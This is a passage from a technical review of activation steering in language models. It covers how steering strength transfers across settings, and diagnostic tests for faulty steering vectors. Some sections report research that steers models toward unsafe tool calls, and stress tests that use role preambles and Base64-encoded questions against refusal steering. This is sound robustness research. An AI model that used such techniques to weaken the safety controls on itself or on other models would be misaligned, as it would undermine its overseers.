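A simpler way to compare two settings is to divide the effect in the agent by the effect in chat at one strength, as an earlier version of Pinto's paper did. In Qwen2.5-7B, at a coefficient of 24, the agent effect was at least 3.68 times the chat effect. That coefficient lies between the two half-effect strengths, so the agent had nearly reached its plateau while chat was still on the lower half of its curve. In Llama, the half-effect strength differed by only 21 percent between the settings, but the ratio at a coefficient of 4 suggested an almost complete failure to transfer, because the agent showed only 6 percent of the chat effect, too little to distinguish from the effect of random vectors.

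Pinto later calculated the ratio across whole sweeps of strength, and it crossed 1 in every case that could be scored, so the same model would count as an amplifier at one strength and an attenuator at another. The ratio also can't be used to tell the direction of the shift. In 9 of 80 comparisons between a case that shifted up and one that shifted down, the confidence intervals of the two ratios overlapped.

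If both curves rose steadily from the same starting level to the same plateau, a sideways shift alone would put one curve above the other throughout, so the ratio would not cross 1. A little noise could still make it cross near the plateau, where the ratio is close to 1. But Pinto also tested whether the agent curve was an exact shifted copy of the chat curve and rejected that hypothesis. The half-effect strength therefore describes the shift at only one level of effect, and the strength needed for 90 percent of the effect could shift by a different amount.

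### A false shift from broken text

One fit, for OLMo-2-7B, went badly wrong. The sweep continued past the point where the text became incoherent. At a coefficient of 43, none of the 200 chat answers was coherent, so the chat curve had no point at that strength. Two agent answers still counted as coherent, so the agent curve kept its point. The software could not estimate that point's uncertainty and set it to the smallest permitted value, which made the point one of the most heavily weighted in the fit.

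The agent response fell from 0.23 at a coefficient of 30 to 0.01 at 43, and the fitted curve sloped downward. Its midpoint lay between those two coefficients, which implied that the agent needed a coefficient 20.4 higher than chat. The coefficients at which the measured responses first crossed the halfway level implied that the agent needed one 3.6 lower than chat. Pinto excluded the case and does not treat the 3.6 figure as a correction, because a shift can't be identified from the data.

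Comparing the fit with the raw crossing points is an easy check. The two methods gave different directions for the shift in two of eight fitted cases, the same two that a separate screen had already rejected.

### Can a better unit or a forecast replace the new sweep?

Switching to relative strength would not have solved the problem. In all five cases tested, activation norms in the agent prompts were 86 to 91 percent of those in chat, so keeping ρ constant would lower the coefficient by 9 to 14 percent. But Qwen2.5-7B needed a 38 percent reduction, and Llama needed an increase.

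Taking the concept score into account made the prediction worse for Llama. Its activations pointed away from the steering direction in both settings, but less so in the agent (−0.18 compared with −0.33). Based on this difference and the change in norm, the half-effect strength should have been about 40 percent lower in the agent, but it was 21 percent higher. Each unit of the coefficient also moved Llama's activations 19 percent further in the agent, which should have reduced the strength needed.

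Relative strength was more useful for comparing models. The half-effect strengths in chat varied 479-fold across six combinations of model and behaviour. Dividing by the activation norm reduced this to 22-fold, and all but the Gemma-3-12B value were within a factor of 2.7 of one another.

Pinto also tried to forecast the shift from measurements made before any text generation. The forecast ranked the first five models perfectly, though five are too few to validate such a rule. For Gemma-3-12B, it predicted an increase in half-effect strength, larger than Llama's relative to the activation norm. The measured strength fell instead, which refuted the rule.

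Pinto tried building the vector from agent prompts in one model, and this did not remove the shift. The agent format itself may be the cause. Pinto designed an experiment to test this by editing the format, but never ran it.

### New tasks and languages

Even a change of writing task can alter the effect of a given strength. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tuned vectors for 36 writing traits on short questions, keeping mean coherence at 75 or above. They then used the same strengths for summaries and emails in a Qwen model and a Llama model. In both models, second-person narration and header use became much weaker, while tweet style became stronger. The new tasks also used a different judge and rating scale, so some of the change may come from the scoring. Without a new sweep of strengths, we can't tell which of the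 weakened traits a different strength would restore.

Bonás and colleagues tested how well directions for unsafe tool calls work in other languages when the steering strength is kept the same. In Ministral-3-8B, steering away from unsafe calls reduced them by 5.1 percentage points when the direction came from the same language as the prompt and by 4.9 points when it came from a different one. In Llama-3.1-8B, the reduction was 44.4 points with the same language and 20.0 points with a different one.

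The Hindi results in Llama help explain the loss. Directions from other languages reduced unsafe calls on Hindi prompts by only 5.4 points, while the Hindi direction reduced them by 39.6 points at the same strength. That strength is therefore enough to affect Hindi prompts, and the directions from other languages seem to be partly wrong for them. Increasing the strength might still recover some of the effect. This would look like a sideways shift in the curve of effect against strength, until the growing off-target part of the change damaged the text.

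Bonás and colleagues tested ordinary tool use only in English, where accuracy changed by −2.8 to +1.2 points across all their interventions. This doesn't show that the same strength is harmless in Hindi.

They also reused the settings in simulated environments where the tools actually ran. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering lowered the share of runs with an unsafe action from 59.5 to 41.5 percent, a drop of 18 points. The same vector produced a 25-point drop in the original test, which only recorded proposed calls. In Ministral-3-8B, the reduction was smaller and not statistically significant.

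### Moving a direction into a larger model

A vector from a small model can't be added directly to a larger one, because their activations have different coordinates and often different numbers of entries. Bonás and colleagues ran both models on the same 1,024 harmless prompts and fitted a linear map from the smaller model's activations to the larger model's. They used the map to convert the direction, then scaled the result to length one. The scaling discards any information about strength, so they chose a new strength for each larger model, measured in units of natural variation, and kept damage to tool use within set limits.

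| Smaller model → larger model | Strength in each | Change in unsafe calls in each |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3 8B → 14B | −0.25 → −1 | −6.0 → −7.7 points |
| Llama-3.1 8B → 70B | −4 → −4 | −26.5 → −35.2 points |

The effect carried over in both families, but in Ministral it took four times the strength. In the Qwen models, unsafe calls were too rare for this selection procedure to find a strength that reduced them.

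Directions for steering toward unsafe calls could perform very differently even when each had its own tuned strength. In Qwen3.5-27B, the mapped direction raised the rate of unsafe calls by 76.0 points, while a direction built in that model raised it by only 0.9. In Llama-3.1-70B, the mapped direction raised the rate by 27.5 points, and the model's own direction raised it by 76.8. Differences this large therefore probably reflect the directions more than the calibration.

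Random directions changed the rate by at most 1.6 points in the larger models. But in Llama-3.1-70B, a direction built with shuffled labels raised it by 46.5 points, more than the mapped direction did. The mapped direction clearly has an effect that random directions don't, but this comparison gives no evidence that the behaviour labels caused it.

### Stress tests at one fixed strength

*FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that sets one steering strength using calibration data and keeps it while the prompts change. The changes include a preamble that gives the model a role, answer options labelled 1 and 2 instead of A and B, translation into Chinese, and questions encoded in Base64, which turns text into strings of letters and digits. The table shows the average probability of the refusing answer on two-choice questions, with steering by Contrastive Activation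 Addition.

| Model | Unsteered | Steered | Role preamble | New labels | Base64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

The role preamble and new labels had small and mixed effects, while Base64 brought every model to about 0.5, the level expected from guessing on a two-choice question. The models most likely could not read the encoded questions. If so, the result is weak evidence about steering.

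The benchmark's robustness score is also hard to interpret. Ding and colleagues divide the score under stress by the steered score on ordinary prompts and require at least 0.80 in the worst case. If stress reduces every model to guessing, any model that started at 0.625 or below will pass. Gemma-7B, the only one of the four above that passed, had started at 0.58. The ratio also doesn't subtract the unsteered model's score under the same stress. The role preamble may have made Llama-2-13B-Chat more likely to refuse even without steering, in which case the rise from 0.75 to 0.86 would not mean that steering had become more effective.

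One of the stress tests rebuilds the vectors from a tenth of the data. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, a vector based on the first principal component had lowered the hallucination score from 0.59 to 0.36, but the version built from less data raised it to 0.70. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the smaller sample may have reversed the vector. A new sweep of strengths that included negative values would show whether this happened.

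### The minimum recheck

Before reusing a strength, a researcher should run the unsteered model in the new setting, then test about five strengths around the old one. Testing 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.5 and 2 times the old strength would cover the shifts that Pinto found between chat and agents. It would not have covered the fourfold change in Ministral, so the researcher should extend the sweep if the best result is at either end.

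Every strength needs a coherence score as well as a trait score, on outputs as long as those in actual use. Herbster and colleagues found that repetition in long conversations also depended on the vector. When they steered Llama 3.3 70B against dismissive behaviour with a fixed coefficient, the share of repeated four-word sequences within an answer rose from about 4 percent to 18 percent by the ninth turn, but it stayed below 5 percent with the honesty vector. A recheck on single answers, or with only the honesty vector, would have missed the increase.

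The researcher should also run at least five random vectors of the same length in the new setting, at both the old strength and the new one. An agent that can no longer format its output correctly may stop calling tools, and a crude scorer could count that as a refusal. If random vectors produce the same change as the old vector, the change is not evidence that the old vector's direction still works.

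Choosing the strength that scores best out of several overstates how well it works, so the final test needs different prompts. Kelkar and colleagues tuned each coefficient on one half of their questions and tested it mainly on the other half, and they compared it with ten random vectors at the same coefficient. With 100 prompts for tuning and 100 for the final test, the recheck takes about 1,800 answers: 100 unsteered, 500 for the sweep, 1,000 for the random vectors and 200 for the final test with and without steering.

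If another strength restores the old effect within the coherence limit, the researcher can use that strength. If none does, the largest effect achievable within that limit has fallen, and the next step is to change the vector, the layer or the choice of tokens.

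## Faults that remain at every strength

When no strength gives enough of the effect without breaking the text, the direction may be faulty, and the fix depends on the fault. Some of these faults barely lower the average score, so the strength curve for a whole test set can look normal despite them.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

Early papers on steering mostly reported average effects, but Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) looked at individual inputs in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They built difference-of-means vectors for 40 sets of multiple-choice questions and steered Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat at seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5. For each question, they fitted a line to the logit difference between the answer that matches the behaviour and the other answer. A negative slope means raising the multiplier makes the behaviour less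 likely. In several sets, almost half of the questions had negative slopes. In some sets, the slopes formed two separate clusters, one of them below zero.

The answer letters explained part of this. Although the researchers had randomized which letter stood for the behaviour, one corrigibility vector worked better when the matching answer was B, and a self-awareness vector worked better when it was A. Suppose, for example, that a vector raises the logit of the matching answer by 1 per unit of strength and the logit of B relative to A by 1.5. The matching answer then gains 2.5 when it is B and loses 0.5 when it is A. The average is +1, but half of the questions move the wrong way at every positive strength. A strength of −2 would raise the matching answer by 1 on those questions, but only because the push toward A (+3) outweighs the push away from the behaviour (−2).

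Braun investigated why some behaviours steer more reliably than others, using 36 question sets of the same kind and Llama 2 7B Chat. Braun built each vector from 250 pairs and tested it on 500 other questions. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all questions, but the share ranged from 3 to 50 percent between behaviours. Agreement among the training pairs, measured as the average cosine between each pair's difference and the steering vector, predicted much of this variation. Behaviours with higher agreement had larger average effects and fewer questions with the opposite effect.

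Disagreement also shortens the steering vector, because differences that point in different directions partly cancel in the average. If Δ is the difference for one pair and θ is its angle to the steering vector v, then

‖v‖ = average of ‖Δ‖ · cos θ.

Braun divided the average length of the differences Δ by the length of the vector v. This ratio, which cannot be less than 1, was near 2 for the behaviours that steered best and above 4 for those that steered worst. If all the differences are about equally long, their average cosine with v is 1 divided by this ratio, or about 0.5 for the best behaviours and below 0.25 for the worst. So even for the best behaviours, a typical difference points about 60 degrees away from v.

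A short vector has little effect at α = 1, so it is easy to mistake disagreement for a scale error. Raising α compensates for the lost length but doesn't change the angles. Dividing the vector by its norm hides the short length that signals disagreement, so the ratio is worth recording first.

Braun's averages were probably accurate but unsuitable for many individual inputs. Independent noise in each pair would also lower the agreement, but averaging removes most of it. Under the noise model from the section on geometry, a ratio of 4 with 250 pairs still gives a vector whose cosine with the true mean is about 0.97, so having too few pairs does not explain the result.

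However, high agreement does not guarantee good steering. Braun also built vectors from prompts that told the model to show or avoid the behaviour. These pairs agreed so well that ten of them gave almost the same vector as 500, with a cosine above 0.95 for most behaviours, but the vectors did not steer better. The shared instruction probably raises the agreement by itself, so agreement is more useful for comparing behaviours within one prompt format than for comparing formats.

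For behaviours that were hard to steer, the positive and negative activations overlapped along the steering vector, but linear discriminant analysis, a method for separating two groups, found a direction along which they didn't overlap. This is weak evidence that a better steering direction existed, because Braun measured the separation on the same 1,000 activations used to find the direction, and in 4,096 dimensions some direction will almost always separate 1,000 points perfectly.

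In a sweep, disagreement shows up as a shallow average curve, with some individual curves rising and others falling. Adjusting only the size of the change for each input would probably help little, because the lengths of the pair differences varied about as much, relative to their average, in easy behaviours as in hard ones. Choosing the sign for each input can help if some responses are reversed and a controller can predict which ones. If the pair differences fall into several groups, the researcher needs a separate vector for each group.

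### A vector that carries the answer format

A vector's effect can also depend more on the format of the answers than on their meaning. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* tests for this with descriptions of social situations, such as cooking on a boat, which is taboo for the engineer but expected of the chef. The steering vectors come from prompts in which A means taboo, B means normal and C means expected. The study keeps the vector, layer and strength fixed and changes only what the letters mean. If A now means expected, a vector that encodes the judgement "expected" should steer the model towards A, while one that encodes the letter C will still steer it towards C.

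The effects below are changes in log-probability margins, averaged over four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, after subtracting the effects of random vectors. The last column shows the effects predicted for a vector that only raises one letter and lowers another by the same amount.

| Meaning of A / B / C | Effect toward the original letter | Effect toward the intended label | Label effect if only letters moved |
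|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo / normal / expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 | 0 |
| Normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 | −1.50 |
| Normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 | −1.54 |

After every reassignment, the vectors pushed harder toward the original letter than toward the intended label. But the label effects were at or above the letters-only prediction, so the vectors also seem to encode some of the labels' meaning.

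Most of the letter effect came from a small part of each vector, the part that most directly affects the letters' logits. This part had 15.4 percent of the vector's squared length and produced 96.3 percent of the letter effect, while the remainder produced about 1 percent. The remainder also had little effect on the intended label, at 0.006 on a scale of answer probabilities, compared with 0.215 for the full vector's letter effect. Stretching the remainder to the full vector's length changed almost nothing, but this made it only 9 percent longer, so the test provides little evidence about much higher strengths.

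Building the vector from activations before the answer options appeared cut the letter effect by 98 percent, but it also reduced the label effect from 0.017 to 0.007. Averaging the vectors from all six letter assignments worked better. At the same length as the original vector, this balanced vector favoured the label over the letter in three of the four models, whereas the original did so only in Qwen2.5 7B. Balancing reduced the effect in the original format from 4.6 to 1.3, but raised it from 2.8 to 3.9 when the model answered with the labels themselves. The test used the same six assignments as the construction, so it does not show how well the balanced vector works in new formats.

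The fault does not appear in every experiment. On a dataset of actions that the models had to judge as bad, ok or good, the average effect followed the label under all five reassignments. That experiment also used different layers and a different strength, so the dataset may not be the only reason for the different result.

A vector that promotes answer letters instead of the intended behavior typically has a steep strength curve in the original format that flattens or reverses when the letters change meaning. Choosing the strength for each input could reverse the vector whenever the letters are reversed, but the vector would still only select answer letters, which free text does not have. The study therefore also tested Panickssery and colleagues' vectors on free text from two Llama 2 models. The refusal vector had a large multiple-choice effect but did not increase refusals in free text,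 while the sycophancy vector increased sycophancy only in free text. Exchanging the letters barely changed the refusal vector's multiple-choice effect, so the difference between multiple-choice and free-text results seems to have other causes as well.

### Straight steps through curved structure

Steering moves an activation along a straight line, but the natural activations for some concepts lie on a curve. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day is four days after Monday. They averaged the layer 28 activations for each correct answer, and the seven averages formed a loop in calendar order.

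Suppose the days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. The midpoint of the straight line from Tuesday to Friday is only 0.22 from the centre and between 0.8 and 1.2 from each of the seven days, so it does not clearly represent any of them. At α = 1, the steered activation reaches Friday and is natural again, but no strength between 0 and 1 gives a natural activation for Wednesday or Thursday.

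Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the activation with 50 points along the straight line, and then with 50 points along a smooth curve through the averages. On the curve, probability passed from each day to the next. On the straight line, it jumped between days that are not neighbours, and unrelated tokens sometimes became more probable than any single day. The researchers also fitted a curve to the model's unsteered output probabilities and measured how far each steered path strayed from it. These are the distances accumulated along the path:

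| Task | Straight path | Curved path |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters of the alphabet | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

On average, straight steering strayed 2.8 times as far. The researchers also ran the test in reverse, searching for activations that would produce a sequence of natural outputs. For weekdays, these activations were closer to the curve than the straight line was (R² of 0.77 compared with 0.42). The match was weaker for ages (0.47 compared with 0.24).

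This is good evidence for concepts with a known order, but it is less clear that behaviours such as sycophancy lie on curves. Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, tried to measure this by training autoencoders on the activations for several behaviours. They compared the shortest path along the learned surface with the straight-line distance and found ratios well above 1. However, they measured the straight line in the autoencoder's own coordinates, whose scale is arbitrary, so a flat surface would also give a ratio of 5 if the decoder multiplied every distance by 5.

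The curved steering method maps an activation into a space of polynomial features, takes a fixed step there and maps the result back, so the direction and length of the resulting change depend on the activation. On artificial data, the method performed about as well as straight steering when curvature was low and clearly better when curvature was high. The results in two small language models were mixed. The table shows the curved method's gain minus straight steering's gain. The first four rows are in percentage points of probability for the matching answer, and the last four are in points on a judge's 100-point scale.

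| Behaviour | Advantage in Llama 3.2 1B | Advantage in Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | +10 | +24.8 |
| Wealth-seeking | +13 | +4.4 |
| Power-seeking | +31 | +12.0 |
| Corrigibility | −4 | +91.3 |
| Humour | −26.7 | −10 |
| Rudeness | −59.6 | +39 |
| Excitement | −3.5 | 0 |
| Sadness | +4.1 | +15 |

The curved method won ten of the sixteen comparisons, lost five and tied one. Curvature may not explain every win. In Llama, for example, the method took longer steps for power-seeking activations that were further from their targets (correlation 0.43). A straight vector with a separate strength for each activation could do the same, but Raval and colleagues did not include one in their comparison. They also found that different groups of corrigibility activations needed different directions, which changing a vector's strength cannot provide.

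When the natural activations follow a curved path, a sweep of strengths gives natural output at each end, with jumps or unrelated text in between. Using a different strength for each token doesn't fix this, because it only moves the activation to another point on the same straight line. For an ordered concept, several short vectors applied in sequence may be enough. If the weekdays lie on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint between two neighbouring days is 0.90 from the centre, so moving one day at a time keeps the activation close to the natural ones.

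### Edits that also change correct answers

A vector can have the intended effect on errors and still do more harm than good. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026) studied solutions in which a model writes one wrong plus or minus sign but does the rest of the calculation correctly. They tested five models with 14 to 72 billion parameters on determinants and integration by parts. They replayed each solution up to the sign, subtracted a "minus" direction at several late layers, and checked whether the model now preferred the other sign. They also applied the edit to correct solutions.

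These are the percentages of signs that changed on the determinant task at the highest of three strengths:

| Sign the model had written | Gemma 3 27B | Mistral Small 24B | Phi-4 14B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minus in a wrong solution | 39 | 34 | 3 | 35 | 28 |
| Minus in a correct solution | 59 | 63 | 1 | 95 | 42 |
| Plus in a wrong solution | 2 | 55 | 3 | 43 | 0 |
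| Plus in a correct solution | 10 | 79 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

In Llama, the edit changed 131 of 138 correct minus signs and none of 72 correct plus signs. Across all models and both tasks, random vectors of the same size changed only 1 of 923 minus signs in wrong solutions, so the effect depends on the direction. But the direction represents "minus" rather than "wrong". In every model except Phi-4, which hardly responded, minus signs changed more often in correct solutions than in wrong ones.

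In Llama's wrong solutions, the edit changed 42 minus signs, repairing 33 and reversing 9 that were already correct. That is a net repair of about 20 percent of the minus signs in wrong solutions, against damage to 95 percent of those in correct ones. The edit therefore reduces errors only if more than about 83 percent (95/115) of the minus signs it acts on come from wrong solutions. For Gemma and Qwen, where every change in a wrong solution was a repair, the break-even share is about 60 percent. Applying the edit to every minus sign would therefore add more errors than it removed in any model that usually gets them right.

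A sweep over wrong solutions alone would hide this fault, because in four of the five models more of the minus signs in those solutions changed as the strength rose. The warning sign is that damage to correct cases also rises. Lowering the strength reduces both the changes to wrong solutions and the damage to correct ones. Setting the strength separately for each input would help only if it were zero for most of the correct signs, as in the methods that decline to steer, and that requires a way to detect the errors.

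Agarwal and colleagues did not find such a signal in their sign direction. Copying average activations from correct solutions into wrong ones fixed almost none of them, although copying from wrong solutions into correct ones broke many correct answers in Mistral. It is still unknown whether some other direction separates wrong minus signs from correct ones. For determinants, an outside program can check each term's sign from its position, but it could also use the position to write the sign itself.

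Phi-4's resistance to the edit was partly due to the shared strength being too low. The wrong determinant signs led the correct ones by a median of 17.8 logits, and about 15 late layers contributed to that gap. Setting the strength separately for each case changed about half of the signs, compared with 3 percent at the shared strength. So a per-input strength can overcome some resistance, but it does not make the edit selective.

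The study scored only the sign. It could not reliably score complete solutions, because at high strength many ended without a readable answer. Its figures are therefore better evidence of control over one token than of correct mathematics.

### Is off-axis movement always an error?

The error split counts any movement at right angles to the intended change as error. In Gao and colleagues' rival account, the Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis, some of that movement is part of the concept. They assume that each concept has a fixed direction, that these directions overlap, and that a natural change in an activation mixes several concepts. The parts of those concepts at right angles to the overall change then cancel out.

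For example, suppose the natural change for one prompt is (1, 0), with the target concept contributing (0.8, 0.6) and the other concepts contributing (0.2, −0.6). A steering vector that exactly matched the target concept's contribution would have a cosine of 0.8 with the natural change, and so a direction error of 0.36 under the split. Its off-axis part, 0.6, belongs to the concept, but counts as error because the steering vector lacks the other concepts' contribution of −0.6, which normally cancels it.

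The natural change is the axis of the cylinder, and the off-axis part of a steering vector points at some angle around it. According to Gao and colleagues, the target concept appears sooner if it dominates the off-axis part and later if other concepts do. They call the favourable ranges of angles sensitive sectors. When they optimized steering vectors for individual prompts and tested different angles, the favourable angles stayed roughly the same along the axis.

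They also prove that the natural change and the steering vector together do not fully determine the sectors. If there are more concepts than dimensions, different mixtures of concepts can produce the same natural change but have different sectors. This fits their earlier result that prompts with similar activation changes did not need similar strengths. It is also compatible with Braun's findings, because agreement among pairs can predict how well a behaviour steers on average without predicting the result for one prompt.

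In the earlier experiment, removing the off-axis part delayed both the concept and the invalid outputs. This is weaker evidence for the hypothesis than it appears, because the removal also shortens the vector. If the cosine with the axis is 0.5, removal halves the vector's length, and a shorter vector would delay both effects even if the off-axis part were useless. A better test would compare the highest trait score each version reaches at the same coherence, where a lower score for the trimmed vector would mean the off-axis part was helping.

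If Gao and colleagues are right, a low cosine in activation space means that the intervention takes an unusual route, but it may still be harmless. Researchers should then count off-axis movement as error only where it causes unwanted changes in the output. The hypothesis would also mean that no automatic rule based only on the prompt's natural change could reliably predict the right strength. Trying several strengths on the prompt itself would still work, though this requires generating several answers. If the off-axis part mostly promotes other concepts, that prompt needs a different direction.

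### From symptom to next test

The table is for sweeps that include negative strengths and keep the scores for each input. A symptom can have more than one cause, so the last column gives a test that would help confirm the fault.

| Symptom | Likely fault | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Almost every input moves the wrong way | Reversed sign | Repeat the sweep with the vector reversed |
| Individual curves have the same shape but rise at different strengths | Scale error that varies between inputs | Set the strength for each input and check whether the gain holds on new inputs |
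| The average curve is shallow, and individual curves run both up and down | Inputs disagree | Measure the cosine of each training pair with the vector, then group the pairs and build a vector for each group |
| The effect disappears or reverses when the answer letters change meaning | The vector carries the answer format | Build a vector from balanced letter assignments and test it on free text |
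| Both ends of the path look natural, but the output jumps or becomes unrelated in between | Curved path | Plot the average activations for the intermediate values and steer through them in short steps |
| Errors disappear, but correct answers of the same kind break too | Unselective edit | Calculate the break-even share of errors and look for a detector that exceeds it |
| Nothing changes before the text breaks, and random vectors do as well | Irrelevant direction, or a preference too strong for the edit | Measure the logit margin, then edit more layers with a strength set for each input |
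| Inputs with similar natural changes need very different strengths | Helpful or harmful off-axis parts | Remove the off-axis part and compare trait scores at equal coherence |
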